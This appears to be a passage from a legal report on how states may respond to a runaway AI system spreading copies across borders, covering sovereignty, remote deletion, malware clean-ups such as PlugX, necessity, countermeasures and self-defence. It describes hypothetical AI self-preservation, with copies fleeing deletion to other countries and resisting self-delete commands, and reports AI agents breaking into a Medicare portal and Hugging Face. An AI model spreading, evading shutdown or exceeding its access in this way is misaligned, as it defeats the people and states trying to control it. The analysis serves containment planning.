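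The Kursk lay outside Russia's territorial waters, but Russia's consent still mattered because a warship on the high seas is immune from the authority of every state except its own. Russia had reason to worry about secrets, since the Kursk was one of its most modern submarines and the rescuers came from NATO members. The navy also wanted to avoid the embarrassment of needing them. Russian investigators later concluded that the survivors had died within about eight hours, too soon for any foreign team to reach them. Others think they lived longer. Nobody knew whether they were still alive when Russia turned the offers down, so the delay risked their lives.

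Russia acted differently five years later. On 4 August 2005 the small rescue submersible AS-28 became tangled in nets and cables off the Kamchatka peninsula, about 190 metres down, with seven men on board. Russia asked Britain, Japan and the United States for help the next day. A British team flew in with a remotely operated vehicle, worked from a Russian ship and cut the submersible free on 7 August, and all seven men survived.

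Russia still cared about secrecy, as the cables reportedly belonged to an underwater surveillance system. But the public anger over the Kursk had shown the government how much a delay could damage it. Russia had also signed an agreement with NATO on submarine rescue in 2003 and taken part in a rescue exercise just weeks before the accident, so the navies knew whom to call. The comparison with the Kursk is imperfect, since a small submersible contains fewer secrets than a nuclear submarine. The British team's help may also have been easier to accept because the team brought a machine that could cut cables and the Russians decided where to put it.

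Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar on 2 May 2008 and left about 138,000 people dead or missing. The military government accepted some supplies but kept most foreign relief workers out for weeks. It feared that they would encourage opposition to its rule, especially just before a referendum on a new constitution. It also feared an invasion. American, British and French warships carrying aid were waiting off the coast. The French foreign minister suggested that the Security Council should authorise aid without the government's consent, which is unlikely to have eased that fear, even if he meant well.

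A new intermediary helped end the deadlock. On 19 May the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Myanmar belongs, agreed to lead an international relief effort. Four days later the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, met the head of Myanmar's government and said afterwards that the government would admit aid workers of all nationalities. ASEAN, the UN and Myanmar then coordinated the work. The warships left in June without permission to deliver their aid.

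Myanmar's refusal was very probably arbitrary under the 2016 articles, because its own response was plainly inadequate and it had no sufficient alternative. But the legal argument seems to have achieved less than offering a helper the generals did not see as a threat. In all three cases, the government accepted help more willingly when it came through people it knew or in a form it could control. This suggests that in an AI emergency D should look for an acceptable intermediary at the start. D should also practise with B beforehand, because they may not have several weeks to build trust during the emergency.

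### When the system is in a military laboratory

Now suppose the copies are running in a military laboratory in B and disrupting hospitals in B and C. People are dying, so B is an affected state. D has the best experts and offers to send them. B refuses because the experts would see its weapons research.

The 2016 articles contain no general exception for military secrets. They do not apply where the law of armed conflict governs the response to a disaster, but a peacetime incident at a military laboratory is not an armed conflict. B's concern about secrecy is still legitimate, because access to the machines could show D's team how B's weapons work or how to defeat them. The risk is greater if D is a rival. The question is how much help B can refuse for this reason.

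Guidance that Oxford academics prepared for the UN in 2016 is useful here, although it deals with relief in armed conflicts. It treats a refusal as arbitrary if, among other things, it goes further than is necessary and proportionate to protect a legitimate interest. Under this test, B has to consider each form of help separately and cannot refuse them all simply because the laboratory is secret.

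| B's reason for refusing | Likely assessment |
|---|---|
| B's own team is making progress | Reasonable, unless the team clearly begins to fail |
| An ally of B has already sent suitable experts | Reasonable |
| D insists on taking a copy of the weights | Reasonable, because D does not need to keep a copy to end the emergency |
| D's engineers would see secret weapons research | Reasonable for keeping them out of the laboratory, but not for refusing advice by telephone |
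| B does not want the public to know that it lost control | Arbitrary |
| B gives no reason or does not reply | Probably arbitrary if the need is obvious and B has had time to answer |

B could disconnect the laboratory itself and let D's engineers work on any copies elsewhere in the country. It could also describe the system's behaviour to them without showing them the machines, or accept D's search tools and have its own staff run them, much as the British vehicle worked under Russian supervision. If B distrusts D's software, it could ask an ally to inspect it first. Each of these takes longer than letting D's team in, and at some point the delay becomes too serious for B's interest in secrecy to justify. Safeguards such as escorts and limits on what the visitors may record should bring that point forward because they reduce the risk to B's secrets.

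B's own assessment of its progress deserves some respect at first, since outsiders cannot see inside the laboratory, but it deserves less with every failed attempt. Russia took four days to accept help for the Kursk and about one day to request it for the AS-28. If an AI system is still spreading, B might have only hours to decide.

B should also give reasons for refusing help. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), France had refused to give Djibouti a criminal case file. Their treaty let either country refuse such requests for reasons of security or other essential interests. The International Court of Justice accepted that France had wide discretion, but said that it had to use it in good faith. It also found that France had broken the treaty's requirement to give Djibouti its reasons. The 2016 articles do not expressly require reasons, but the new treaty should. B could give them without revealing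 anything secret, for instance by saying that it will accept remote advice but no visitors.

If B rejects all these options, has no other help and cannot stop the copies itself, its refusal is almost certainly arbitrary. The articles would still give D no right to enter the laboratory.

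## When remote action on computers abroad breaches sovereignty

If State B refuses to admit State D's engineers, D may still be able to reach the machines over the internet. An engineer in D could log in to the data centre and delete the copies before anyone in B noticed. Governments agree that D's officials may not enter the building without permission, but they disagree on whether a command sent from abroad breaks the same rule.

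### A binding rule or only a principle

The United Kingdom takes the most permissive position. As Attorney General, Wright (2018) called sovereignty fundamental in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, but was not persuaded that it creates a separate rule against interfering with computers in another state. In the British view, a remote operation below the use of force is generally unlawful only if it amounts to intervention, which requires coercion. The UK Government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) repeats this view and adds that any prohibition must be clearly established in custom or a treaty. In *International Law in Future Frontiers*, Braverman (2022), a later Attorney General, also wanted to protect the legitimate activity that crosses borders online "millions of times a second".

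France takes almost the opposite view. According to the French Ministry of Defense's *National position of France (2019)*, a state breaches French sovereignty if it attacks French systems or produces any effects on French territory by digital means. The gravity of the breach mainly affects how France responds.

The African Union (2024) considers any unauthorised access by a state to computers in another state unlawful, even if it causes no harm. It fears that requiring a minimum level of harm would in practice favour the most powerful states, which have the skills to enter other countries' networks. It also rejects foreign law enforcement on a state's territory as a response to unlawful cyber activity coming from there. The union's Peace and Security Council adopted this position unanimously, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in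 Cyberspace*.

Wheatley (2023), in *Election hacking, the rule of sovereignty, and deductive reasoning*, lists 18 states that accept a binding rule of sovereignty, including China, France and Germany, and two that reject it, the United Kingdom and the United States. American officials have been more guarded than British ones, and accept that some remote operations may be unlawful even without coercion. Most states had not given an opinion. The African position has since strengthened the first group considerably, but Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, point out that the final report of the UN's working group on the subject still records diverse views on sovereignty.

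The best evidence for a binding rule comes from disputes about physical territory. Schmitt and Vihul, who edited *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, note in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* that in *Corfu Channel* the International Court of Justice condemned Britain's minesweeping as a violation of Albania's sovereignty, not as intervention or a use of force. This precedent is awkward for D because sweeping mines also removes a danger. Sceptics reply that Britain sent warships, and that a naval operation is weak evidence of how the law treats a few commands sent over a cable.

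Wheatley observes that the governments that blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, two destructive cyberattacks of 2017, did not explicitly call the attacks violations of sovereignty. He concludes that state practice online cannot prove the rule by itself, though he derives a narrow version of it from what it means to be a sovereign state. D would still be unwise to rely on the British view. If B shares the French or African position, it will treat a secret rescue as a breach, and most governments that have published an opinion will probably have some sympathy with B.

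### Damage, loss of function and government functions

The *Tallinn Manual* accepts the rule against violating another state's sovereignty but does not treat every intrusion as a breach. The intrusion must either infringe the state's territorial integrity to a sufficient degree or interfere with the work of its government.

Physical damage is the clearest breach of sovereignty. If D's commands made the servers in B overheat and catch fire, D would have breached B's sovereignty. The experts also agreed that there is a breach when a machine stops working and needs physical repair, such as replacing its hard drives. They disagreed about less serious effects. Some would have included an operation that forces the owner to reinstall the operating system, or one that only deletes data.

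The Czech Republic offers a possible middle position. Its list of sovereignty violations, reproduced by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, includes disruption with a significant impact on national security, the economy, public health or the environment. By that standard, deleting one customer's files would probably not violate sovereignty, but disconnecting a hospital network would.

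A foreign state can interfere with B's government functions without causing any damage, for example by stopping B from collecting taxes or holding an election. It can also usurp a function by doing something that only B's government has the right to do. The manual's example is a police force that collects evidence by taking over servers in another country without that country's consent. The servers in the example control a botnet, which is a network of infected computers.

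D could easily breach B's sovereignty in the same way. Deciding that a private company's server is a public danger and shutting it down is normally a job for B's own police or regulators, even if deleting a runaway system might leave B's hardware in better condition than before. Wheatley's narrow version of the rule mainly prohibits this kind of remote act. It allows most other remote operations, including many hostile ones, so on his reasoning D's rescue might be unlawful where ordinary sabotage would not be. This odd result follows from treating the rule as protecting B's authority rather than its computers.

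The closest case Schmitt and Vihul discuss is an operation against terrorist websites on servers abroad. The manual leaves open whether this is legal. Schmitt and Vihul think the state conducting the operation may have a reasonable argument for it if the servers suffer neither physical damage nor loss of function. But they warn that every other state could use the same justification, and governments define terrorism very differently. The term "runaway AI" could be stretched in the same way, for instance by a government that wanted to delete a rival's model or one used by dissidents.

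### Why intervention also requires coercion

The ban on intervention covers only coercion. Governments routinely try to influence each other. They criticise foreign laws, offer trade deals and collect information. If every unwelcome attempt counted as intervention, much of ordinary diplomacy would be illegal.

This makes it a poor fit for many rescues. Suppose B is trying to delete the copies and D secretly deletes them first. D has entered B's computers without permission but has not forced B to change any policy. But if B has decided to keep the data centre running because its clinics depend on it, and D shuts it down remotely, D has overridden B's choice, which looks much more like coercion.

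Some lawyers would find coercion only if D forced B into a particular act or omission. Braverman prefers a broader test, under which depriving a state of control over a matter it may decide freely can be enough. The African Union similarly says that coercion need not remove all freedom of choice, and that an unsuccessful attempt also counts. A broad test makes the British position stricter than it first appears. Braverman's examples of possible intervention include making hospital computers fail and cutting off power to healthcare, although she was describing hostile operations, not rescues that went wrong.

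D could argue that B's duty of due diligence means it is not free to let its territory be used to disable hospitals in State C. That argument has some force, but B normally still chooses how to stop the harm. For example, it might isolate ten racks of servers rather than shut down every server in the building, as D would have done.

### Five remote acts

The table applies these views to five acts, assuming that B's government has not consented. The developer in State A carries out the second act on its own service, and D's government carries out the others.

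| Act | British view | Tallinn tests | African Union's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs with the owner's permission | Lawful | Probably lawful, unless it amounts to police work | Doubtful if D logs in to a machine in B |
| Revoking a foreign customer's access | Lawful | Lawful | Probably lawful, since nobody enters a computer in B |
| Deleting a copy on a server in B | Lawful unless coercive | Disputed, but unlawful if hardware needs repair or D usurps a government function | Unlawful |
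| Cutting a network link inside B | Lawful unless coercive | Disputed if brief, unlawful if it disables government services or equipment needs repair | Unlawful |
| Disabling chips in B remotely | Lawful unless coercive | Unlawful if the chips need replacing, otherwise disputed | Unlawful if D accesses the chips |

The owner's permission reduces the legal risk of reading logs but does not remove it, because the owner cannot waive B's sovereignty. The easiest solution is for the owner to send the logs to D. D's officials then don't need to access a computer in B, and the owner has to comply only with B's laws on privacy and secrecy.

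Revoking access is the safest of the five for a similar reason. If a customer in B reaches a model through the developer's service, the developer can close the account on its own servers in A. Companies already vary their services by country. After governments objected to sexualised deepfakes made by Grok, xAI blocked them in places where they were illegal, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026). Cutting off a customer may still breach the company's contract. A's government could also misuse the power, for example by ordering the developer to cut off B's hospitals until B changed its laws. Even then, coercion would be hard to prove, since the Court in *Nicaragua* did not treat an American trade embargo as unlawful intervention.

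It is unclear whether deleting a copy of the model counts as loss of function. The server can no longer run the model, but if the operator wanted it gone, the operator has lost nothing it valued. The answer changes if the same disk holds other customers' work, or if a hospital in B was legitimately using that copy. D's good intentions do not help it, because none of the tests depends on the intruder's motives.

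The legality of cutting a network link depends largely on where D cuts it. D can block traffic from B when it reaches D's own networks, just as it can close its own border. The main telecommunications treaty lets states suspend international services if they immediately notify the others. But changing the settings of a router inside B may breach B's sovereignty. A cable may also carry traffic to third countries, and the African Union says that an operation that impairs computers in a third state may breach that state's sovereignty too.

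Chips could be disabled remotely only if the manufacturer had built in a mechanism for it. A command that permanently destroyed the chips would cause physical damage and clearly breach sovereignty under the Tallinn tests. A chip might also stop working when the manufacturer declines to renew its licence. That is closer to revoking access, although the owner has bought the chip and other customers may depend on it. Governments are already suspicious of such mechanisms. China summoned Nvidia, the American chip designer, over alleged back doors in July 2025, and the company replied that its chips had no kill switches. If B learned that A could disable B's data centres at will, it might have to weigh the benefit in an emergency against the risk of blackmail in a later dispute.

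### When a company's act becomes a state's act

These rules bind states, so it matters whether a state is behind the command. CCDCOE says it is disputed whether a non-state actor can violate sovereignty on its own. The African Union holds that only an act attributable to a state can do so. By that standard, the United States did not violate Australia's sovereignty when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, because nothing suggests that the American government directed the agent.

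If the developer in A breaks into B's data centre on its own initiative and deletes the copies, A has probably not breached B's sovereignty, but the developer's engineers may have committed a crime under B's computer misuse law. If they held a valid contract allowing remote maintenance, they might have done nothing wrong. The deletion becomes A's act if A's government instructed the company to carry it out. Braverman says that a state answers for a corporation it directs or controls just as it would for an armed group, and the French Ministry of Defense says the same about states that use private hackers.

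There are several cases in between:

- A law requiring every developer to be able to shut down its own service does not make each later shutdown A's act.
- An order to close one customer's account is A's act, but A is using its authority over a company at home.
- An order to enter a particular server in B and delete a file makes the intrusion A's own.
- A general grant or a friendly phone call is probably not enough, because the International Court of Justice has required effective control over the particular operation.
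- If A's government later adopts the company's intrusion as its own, A can become responsible for it. Praise alone is normally not enough.

Some companies may prefer a written government order because it protects them from lawsuits at home. Here, the order would make the legal problem worse by turning a private offence into a dispute between two states. A could avoid this by telling the developer to offer its tools to B and wait for an answer.

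### Data access under the Budapest Convention

Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention only lets authorities "access or receive" data stored abroad with the consent of someone entitled to disclose it. For example, if a businesswoman in country C keeps her email on a server in country B, she may let C's police open it from her computer. The article does not give general permission to work on computers abroad, though people sometimes read it that way.

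The committee of the convention's parties interpreted the article fairly narrowly in its 2014 guidance. The authorities must be working on a specific criminal investigation and must know that the data is in another party's territory. A cloud company usually cannot consent for its customers, because it holds their data but does not own it. China and Russia have not joined the convention, and Russia has objected to this article in particular. Parties also have a round-the-clock network of contact points, but Just Security notes that only parties can use it, and only for certain kinds of law enforcement cooperation.

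The article does not authorise deletion. Accessing or receiving data means seeing it or getting a copy, and neither changes what is on the server. Article 19 explicitly tells parties to let their police remove data or make it inaccessible, but only in searches on their own territory. If the drafters had wanted to allow deletion across borders as well, they would presumably have said so, especially in an exception to another state's sovereignty.

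D could therefore use Article 32(b) to obtain logs for a criminal investigation, but not to remove the system. Deletion is simpler if the customer who rents the machines does it. D's engineer can explain by telephone which files to delete, and the customer can type the commands in B. No foreign official then acts on a computer in B, but this works only if the customer can still control the machines.

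### Three clean-ups of malicious software

Police have deleted harmful software from other people's computers on a large scale. In early 2021, hackers broke into email servers running Microsoft Exchange and left web shells, scripts that let them return later. Owners removed thousands, but hundreds remained, according to Hunton's *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* (2021). The FBI kept copies of the remaining shells and sent a command through each one to make the server delete only that shell. The US Justice Department warned that owners might still have to repair the software and expel the hackers from their networks.

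A judge authorised the FBI operation with a search warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. According to Lawfare, an American law publication, the warrant covered several hundred web shells on servers believed to be in the United States. The FBI, which dated the operation to 13 April, also described the servers as being in the United States. The owners received no advance notice, but the FBI tried to inform them, according to Breaking Defense's *Revealed* (2021). Because the operation did not target foreign servers, it largely avoided the question of sovereignty, although a server that only appeared to be in the United States could still have raised it.

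Emotet was a botnet that criminals used to install other malicious software, and most of the computers it infected were outside the United States. American prosecutors counted about 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over Emotet's control servers. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, prepared a replacement file, which infected computers downloaded as if it were a normal Emotet update. The file cut the criminals' connection to those computers and was set to uninstall Emotet on 25 April. It did not remove other malicious software that Emotet had installed.

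The BKA described this as a measure of criminal procedure, but German lawyers questioned whether the law allowed police to alter victims' computers. It is also unclear whether every country with infected machines had agreed. The police changed files only on servers they controlled, and the victims' computers fetched the new file automatically. But the uninstaller changed computers abroad, and under the French definition such a change is an effect produced by digital means.

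France had done something similar in the summer of 2019. Its gendarmes, working with the security company Avast, took over a server that controlled the Retadup worm and used it to disable the worm on more than 850,000 infected computers, most of them in Latin America. Public accounts do not seem to mention consent from the governments there. France published its strict position on sovereignty a few weeks later. Neither operation seems to have drawn a public protest from a foreign government. This suggests that states tolerate harmless clean-ups, but their silence is weak evidence that they consider such operations lawful, particularly if they didn't know about them.

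The PlugX operation dealt with consent much more carefully. PlugX is spying software, and one version spreads through USB drives. Its operators had abandoned a control server whose internet address the French security company Sekoia acquired in September 2023 for $7. Between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses contacted it every day, and over six months Sekoia saw about 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries. (These figures do not equal the number of computers, because several can share an address and addresses change.)

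PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, so Sekoia could have tried to clean all these computers. It decided that a private company should not make that choice for other countries. In April 2024 it proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which each country's authorities would decide whether Sekoia's system should send the command to computers on their territory. French prosecutors and gendarmes began the operation in July 2024, and Europol passed the offer on to other countries.

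By the end of the year, 34 countries had asked for the records of infected addresses, 22 had shown interest in disinfection and ten had gone ahead with it. Sekoia reported about 59,000 disinfection commands sent to some 5,500 addresses. In the United States, the FBI obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and removed PlugX from about 4,250 computers and networks. The FBI had first tested the removal command to make sure it did not affect the computers' normal functions.

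### Using the PlugX model against an AI system

The PlugX model would be useful if copies of an AI system were running in five countries. One team of experts could build the removal tool, and each government could authorise its use at home under its own law. A small state would not have to admit foreign engineers or develop its own tool. A government that did not trust the tool could still ask for the list of affected addresses and handle the removal itself, as many governments apparently preferred with PlugX.

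This approach would not solve the problem of speed, however. About three months passed between Sekoia's proposal and the first disinfections, and most countries where PlugX had appeared never took part. The delay did limited harm because nobody was directing the software from that server any more. An AI system acting to preserve itself could detect that copies were disappearing in one country and move to another whose government was still reviewing the legal questions. Governments would therefore have to authorise the tool before the emergency and start using it at the same time, or at least cut the connections between their data centres first.

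Finding and removing the copies would also be harder. Every infected computer that Sekoia saw was contacting the same address and would obey the same command. A runaway model might contact no fixed address, and responders could not count on a working self-delete command in a system that was trying to avoid deletion. Even PlugX could return from an infected USB drive, and a model could similarly restart from a copy on a disk that was offline during the search.

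Remote deletion could also remove too much. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to run PlugX on an office computer, but a hospital may be using the same open-weight model that has gone out of control elsewhere. A tool that searched only for the weights could not distinguish the two copies. It would need evidence of what each copy was doing, which the local operator is often best placed to provide. People would then have to check at least the doubtful cases, which would give the system more time to spread.

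## Legal grounds for acting without consent

In November 1946 the British navy cleared mines from Albanian waters without Albania's permission. Mines there had killed more than forty sailors three weeks earlier, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. State D could face the same objection if it deletes a runaway system from computers in State B without B's consent. Britain now doubts that such an act breaches any rule, but most governments that have published a view would expect D to have a legal excuse. D could try to rely on necessity, countermeasures, self-defence or authorisation by the UN Security Council.

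### The minesweeping in the Corfu Channel

After the explosions of 22 October, Britain told Albania that it would sweep the channel. Albania refused to allow this inside its territorial waters. An international mine clearance board supported a new sweep, but only if Albania agreed. On 10 November Britain announced that it would begin sweeping in two days. Albania replied that it did not mind a sweep of the shipping channel, but wanted a joint commission to first decide where the channel ran. Britain went ahead anyway, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by, and cut 22 mines.

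According to the ICJ's *Judgment of 9 April 1949*, Britain admitted that it had acted against Albania's clear wishes, but said the matter was extremely urgent. It mainly argued that it had to secure the mines as evidence before anyone could remove them. It presented this first as a special kind of intervention and later as self-help. The Court rejected both arguments. It called the supposed right of intervention "the manifestation of a policy of force" and observed that only the most powerful states could use it.

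The Court treated Albania's failure to carry out its duties after the explosions, and its slow diplomatic replies, as extenuating circumstances in Britain's favour. It granted Albania only a declaration that Britain had broken the law, which was all Albania had requested.

The judgment does not settle every case of rescue. Britain was mainly collecting evidence, and ships could have stayed out of the channel while the two governments argued, whereas the hospitals in State C cannot avoid the danger. But the case shows that a real danger and even a serious failure by the territorial state do not by themselves make it lawful to act without consent. It also suggests that D should take nothing home. Britain sent two of the mines to Malta for examination, and if D similarly kept a copy to study after deleting the others in B, its operation would look much less like a rescue.

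### What necessity requires

A state that pleads necessity must meet all the conditions in Article 25 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2007) explains that it worded the article negatively partly because states might abuse the plea. Germany, for example, pleaded necessity when it occupied Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914.

The leading case on necessity is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, which the ICJ decided in 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 because it feared for the environment and for Budapest's drinking water, and it later pleaded necessity. The Court accepted that the defence exists in customary law but found that Hungary had not met its conditions.

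The interest at stake must be essential, and it may belong to the acting state, its people or the international community as a whole. The Court accepted that Hungary's natural environment qualified, so the lives of hospital patients surely do. Because the patients are in C, C has a simpler claim than D, but D can argue that a system spreading this fast threatens D's own hospitals, or everyone's.

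A grave and imminent peril must threaten that interest. D must establish the peril objectively, not merely suspect it. Some uncertainty is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly shows a peril. A peril years ahead can count as imminent if it is already certain to occur. The Court found the perils Hungary feared too uncertain to meet this test.

The act must also be the only way to protect the interest. The plea fails if the state has a lawful alternative, even one that is more expensive or less convenient. Hungary, for instance, could have protected its drinking water by treating water from the river. Cooperation with other states also counts as an alternative.

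D must not seriously impair an essential interest of B or of the international community. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes necessity as a defence for breaching an obligation to "a less imperilled State", which reflects the comparison between the two states' interests. Deleting copies that nobody in B wants would do B very little harm, but shutting down a data centre on which its ambulances depend could kill people. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines high-altitude nuclear explosions to disable electronics, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. At least the first two could do great damage in states uninvolved in the incident.

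A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger, or if the obligation it breached excludes that plea. Hungary's plea also failed because it had helped to bring about the situation it complained of. Nor can necessity excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart. The prohibition of aggression is one of these norms, so D could hardly plead necessity for bombing the data centre.

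D is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. But the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, so D might never have to defend its decision before an independent body. The excuse also ends once the danger has passed. D must then respect B's sovereignty in full again, and it may still have to compensate B for the losses it caused.

### The *Torrey Canyon* and the convention that followed

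The *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker, ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967 and leaked large amounts of oil. Britain tried detergent, and a salvage team tried to refloat the ship. When everything else had failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The government offered no legal justification, but stressed the extreme danger and that it had tried other means first. No state protested. The Commission treats the episode as support for necessity.

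The case resembles the hypothetical in that a private company's property threatened people who had never agreed to the risk, and Liberia, the state with legal authority over it, was in no position to remove the danger. But the ship lay in waters that belonged to no state, so the bombing interfered with Liberia's authority over one of its ships and not with its territory. If the tanker had been leaking in a Liberian harbour, Britain would have needed a much stronger legal argument for bombing it.

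In 1969, states turned this precedent into the convention on intervention on the high seas after oil pollution accidents. After an accident, a coastal state may take necessary and proportionate measures against a foreign ship if oil poses a grave and imminent danger to its coast and is likely to cause major harm. It must first consult the other affected states, especially the one where the ship is registered, unless it has to act at once. The convention does not apply to warships. A 1973 protocol extended it to other harmful substances.

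Much of this would suit an AI treaty. The treaty might require D to contact B first, let D go ahead if B did not reply in time, and limit D to what the danger required. It could exempt military laboratories as the convention exempts warships. However, the convention applies only on the high seas, and nearly every server is on some state's territory. If states wanted this many safeguards for intervention on the high seas, they would probably be much more reluctant to allow it inside a data centre on a state's territory.

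### Applying necessity to the hypothetical

Suppose the copies are spreading and hospitals in C are failing. According to logs from several hospitals, the commands come from B. The operator there has failed to stop them, and B's government has refused help. D can delete the copies remotely. Now suppose instead that D's intelligence service hears from a single source that a model in B may soon copy itself to other countries. Nobody has been harmed, and D has not contacted B.

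| Condition | Confirmed spread, hospitals failing | One uncertain warning |
|---|---|---|
| Essential interest | Yes for C, arguable for D | Yes, if the warning is right |
| Grave and imminent peril | Yes | No, D only suspects one |
| Only way | Doubtful until C and D have tried the alternatives | No, D can call B and the developer |
| No serious harm to B's essential interests | Met if D deletes only the copies | Unclear, because D may not know what else the machines do |
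| No substantial contribution by D | Met, unless D helped to create the danger | The same |

When hospitals are already failing, D will have most difficulty showing that it had no other way to protect them. C could disconnect its hospitals from the internet and have them work on paper. It could also block traffic from B while State A orders the developer to cancel the access keys. These measures may be slow and expensive, but that does not excuse skipping them. D's argument becomes good only when they have failed or clearly cannot protect the patients, for example because copies of the system are already inside the hospitals' networks. B's refusal helps D because it rules out the most obvious alternative. D must also show that deletion would work. If the same system is attacking C from four other countries, removing it from B alone may not save anyone.

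C could plead necessity more easily than D because the patients are its own, so D might do better to lend its engineers to C. Under the Commission's articles, officials lent by one state to another act for the receiving state if they exercise that state's authority under its direction. C would then be responsible for the operation and could plead necessity on behalf of its own hospitals. If D kept giving the orders, however, D would still be responsible for the operation.

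D cannot establish the peril with only an uncertain warning. Article 25 contains no formula that lets a very large harm make up for weak evidence. D might argue that even a 5% chance of a worldwide catastrophe is a grave peril, which is reasonable as ordinary risk management. A court might be more lenient if the potential harm were enormous, but D could not count on that. If D went ahead and the plea failed, it would owe B full reparation.

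A foreign state could do the most good before the system has copied itself, but that is when its legal position is weakest. By the time the evidence is good enough, there may be too many copies for intervention to work. Even OpenAI did not recognise its own agents until a week after the attack on Hugging Face, so a foreign government would hardly have had a clear case while the break-in was happening.

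Suppose D's own company built the system, so that D is also the home state. The company's conduct is not automatically attributable to D, but the ICJ held in Hungary's case that a state can contribute to a danger by omission. If D had ignored warnings about the developer, or never required it to secure its models, B could argue that D helped cause the emergency. If D had supervised the company properly and the company had deceived it, D's contribution would probably be too small to matter.

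The state with the best tools may therefore find it hardest to justify using them abroad. It can still make the developer cancel keys and close accounts at home, which normally needs no special justification, and it can help B with B's consent. It could also give its tools to C, or to another state that played no part in creating the danger. If it enters B's computers without B's consent and cannot plead necessity, it breaks international law even if it saves lives.

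A related excuse called distress covers officials who break a rule to save lives, such as the crew of a damaged military plane who land abroad without permission. But it applies only when the lives at risk are the officials' own or those of people in their care. The people in C's hospitals are not in the care of D's engineers.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make another state stop a breach or repair the damage. Unlike necessity, it is available only if B has breached an obligation, however dangerous the copies are.

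B's breach would most likely be a failure of due diligence, for example if it knew about the copies and did nothing. That would count as a breach if due diligence is a binding duty, which governments dispute for cyberspace. But if B has made every reasonable effort and failed, it has complied with the duty. C might have only hours to decide whether B is neglecting the problem or is unable to solve it. If C acts on a wrong judgment, it may itself be responsible for a breach, according to the International Law Commission.

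Even when B is clearly at fault, countermeasures are an awkward basis for a rescue. They are meant to put pressure on B, and they should be as reversible as possible. If C freezes the assets of B's government until B isolates the servers, it is using a countermeasure in the normal way. If C deletes the copies itself, it is acting in B's place instead of pressing B to act. C can answer that deletion ends the breach, which is the law's aim, but it would still have difficulty justifying a step that is hard to reverse. Suspending a network connection is easier to defend because C can restore it later.

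Before taking a countermeasure, C must also demand that B comply, and must normally announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. C may delay the announcement and the offer if it has to act urgently to protect its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force.

*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* shows how strict the proportionality requirement can be. After Hungary abandoned the dams, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube's water into a canal on its own side. The Court accepted that Czechoslovakia was responding to a breach by Hungary, but found the diversion disproportionate because it took away Hungary's fair share of the river. C's response could also be disproportionate if it cut all of B off from the internet because of one data centre.

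A countermeasure excuses C only in relation to the state that committed the breach. If copies run in five countries, C needs a breach by each one before it can act against all five. But C does not have to avoid every side effect. A company in a sixth country that loses business because C suspended a link to B usually has no claim, as long as C has not breached a separate obligation to that country.

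D's position is weaker than C's because B has not injured D. The Commission described countermeasures by uninjured states as controversial and the practice as "embryonic", and it left the question open. Governments still disagree. In 2019 Estonia argued that other states may take countermeasures to support an injured state, and France rejected the idea. The Estonian view would help small countries that cannot carry out a cyber operation themselves. It would also let powerful states involve themselves in other countries' disputes, so such countermeasures should at least require a request from the injured state.

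C and D can take unfriendly but lawful measures even if B has not breached any obligation. They can stop voluntary aid, reduce diplomatic contacts or impose an embargo, if no treaty with B forbids it. These measures may persuade a government that is refusing to act, but they will do little if the government does not know how to act.

### Self-defence

Self-defence can justify much more destructive acts, including a military strike. The UN Charter generally bans the use of force between states. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* lists three exceptions: consent, authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence against an armed attack. Deleting some files remotely probably does not amount to force, so D would need to rely on self-defence mainly if it wanted to destroy the data centre or its power supply.

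In *Nicaragua* the ICJ reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Terranova notes that most lawyers would count a cyber operation as an armed attack if it killed a number of people, caused serious injuries or did significant damage to property. The failures in C's hospitals could therefore qualify if many patients died. A system that only stole data, or broke into a website as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, would fall well short.

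Identifying the attacker is much harder, because a runaway system may have neither a state nor an armed group behind it. In a 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in occupied Palestinian territory, the ICJ linked self-defence to an attack by another state. But the Security Council had already referred to the right of self-defence after Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, and many governments now accept that an armed group can carry out an armed attack.

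An attack ordinarily requires somebody who means to attack. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ considered it relevant that the United States had not proved that a mine was meant for American ships. One could argue that intent should make no difference, because without it the patients are in just as much danger and C has the same need to protect them. But if purely accidental harm were enough, a country could invade its neighbour because a dam had burst, which seems a convincing reason not to allow self-defence against accidents. A system that deliberately targets hospitals is a closer case, but the law would have to treat a computer program as an attacker, and there is little sign that governments have accepted this.

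Even if the system's acts counted as an armed attack, C or D would be using force in a country that had not attacked anyone. Some governments say they may do this when the territorial state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. Terranova finds this reasoning in South Africa's defence of its operations in Zambia in 1980, Israel's in Lebanon in 1981 and Turkey's in Iraq in the 1990s. The United States relied on similar principles for the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. Other governments reject the doctrine, and the ICJ has never endorsed it.

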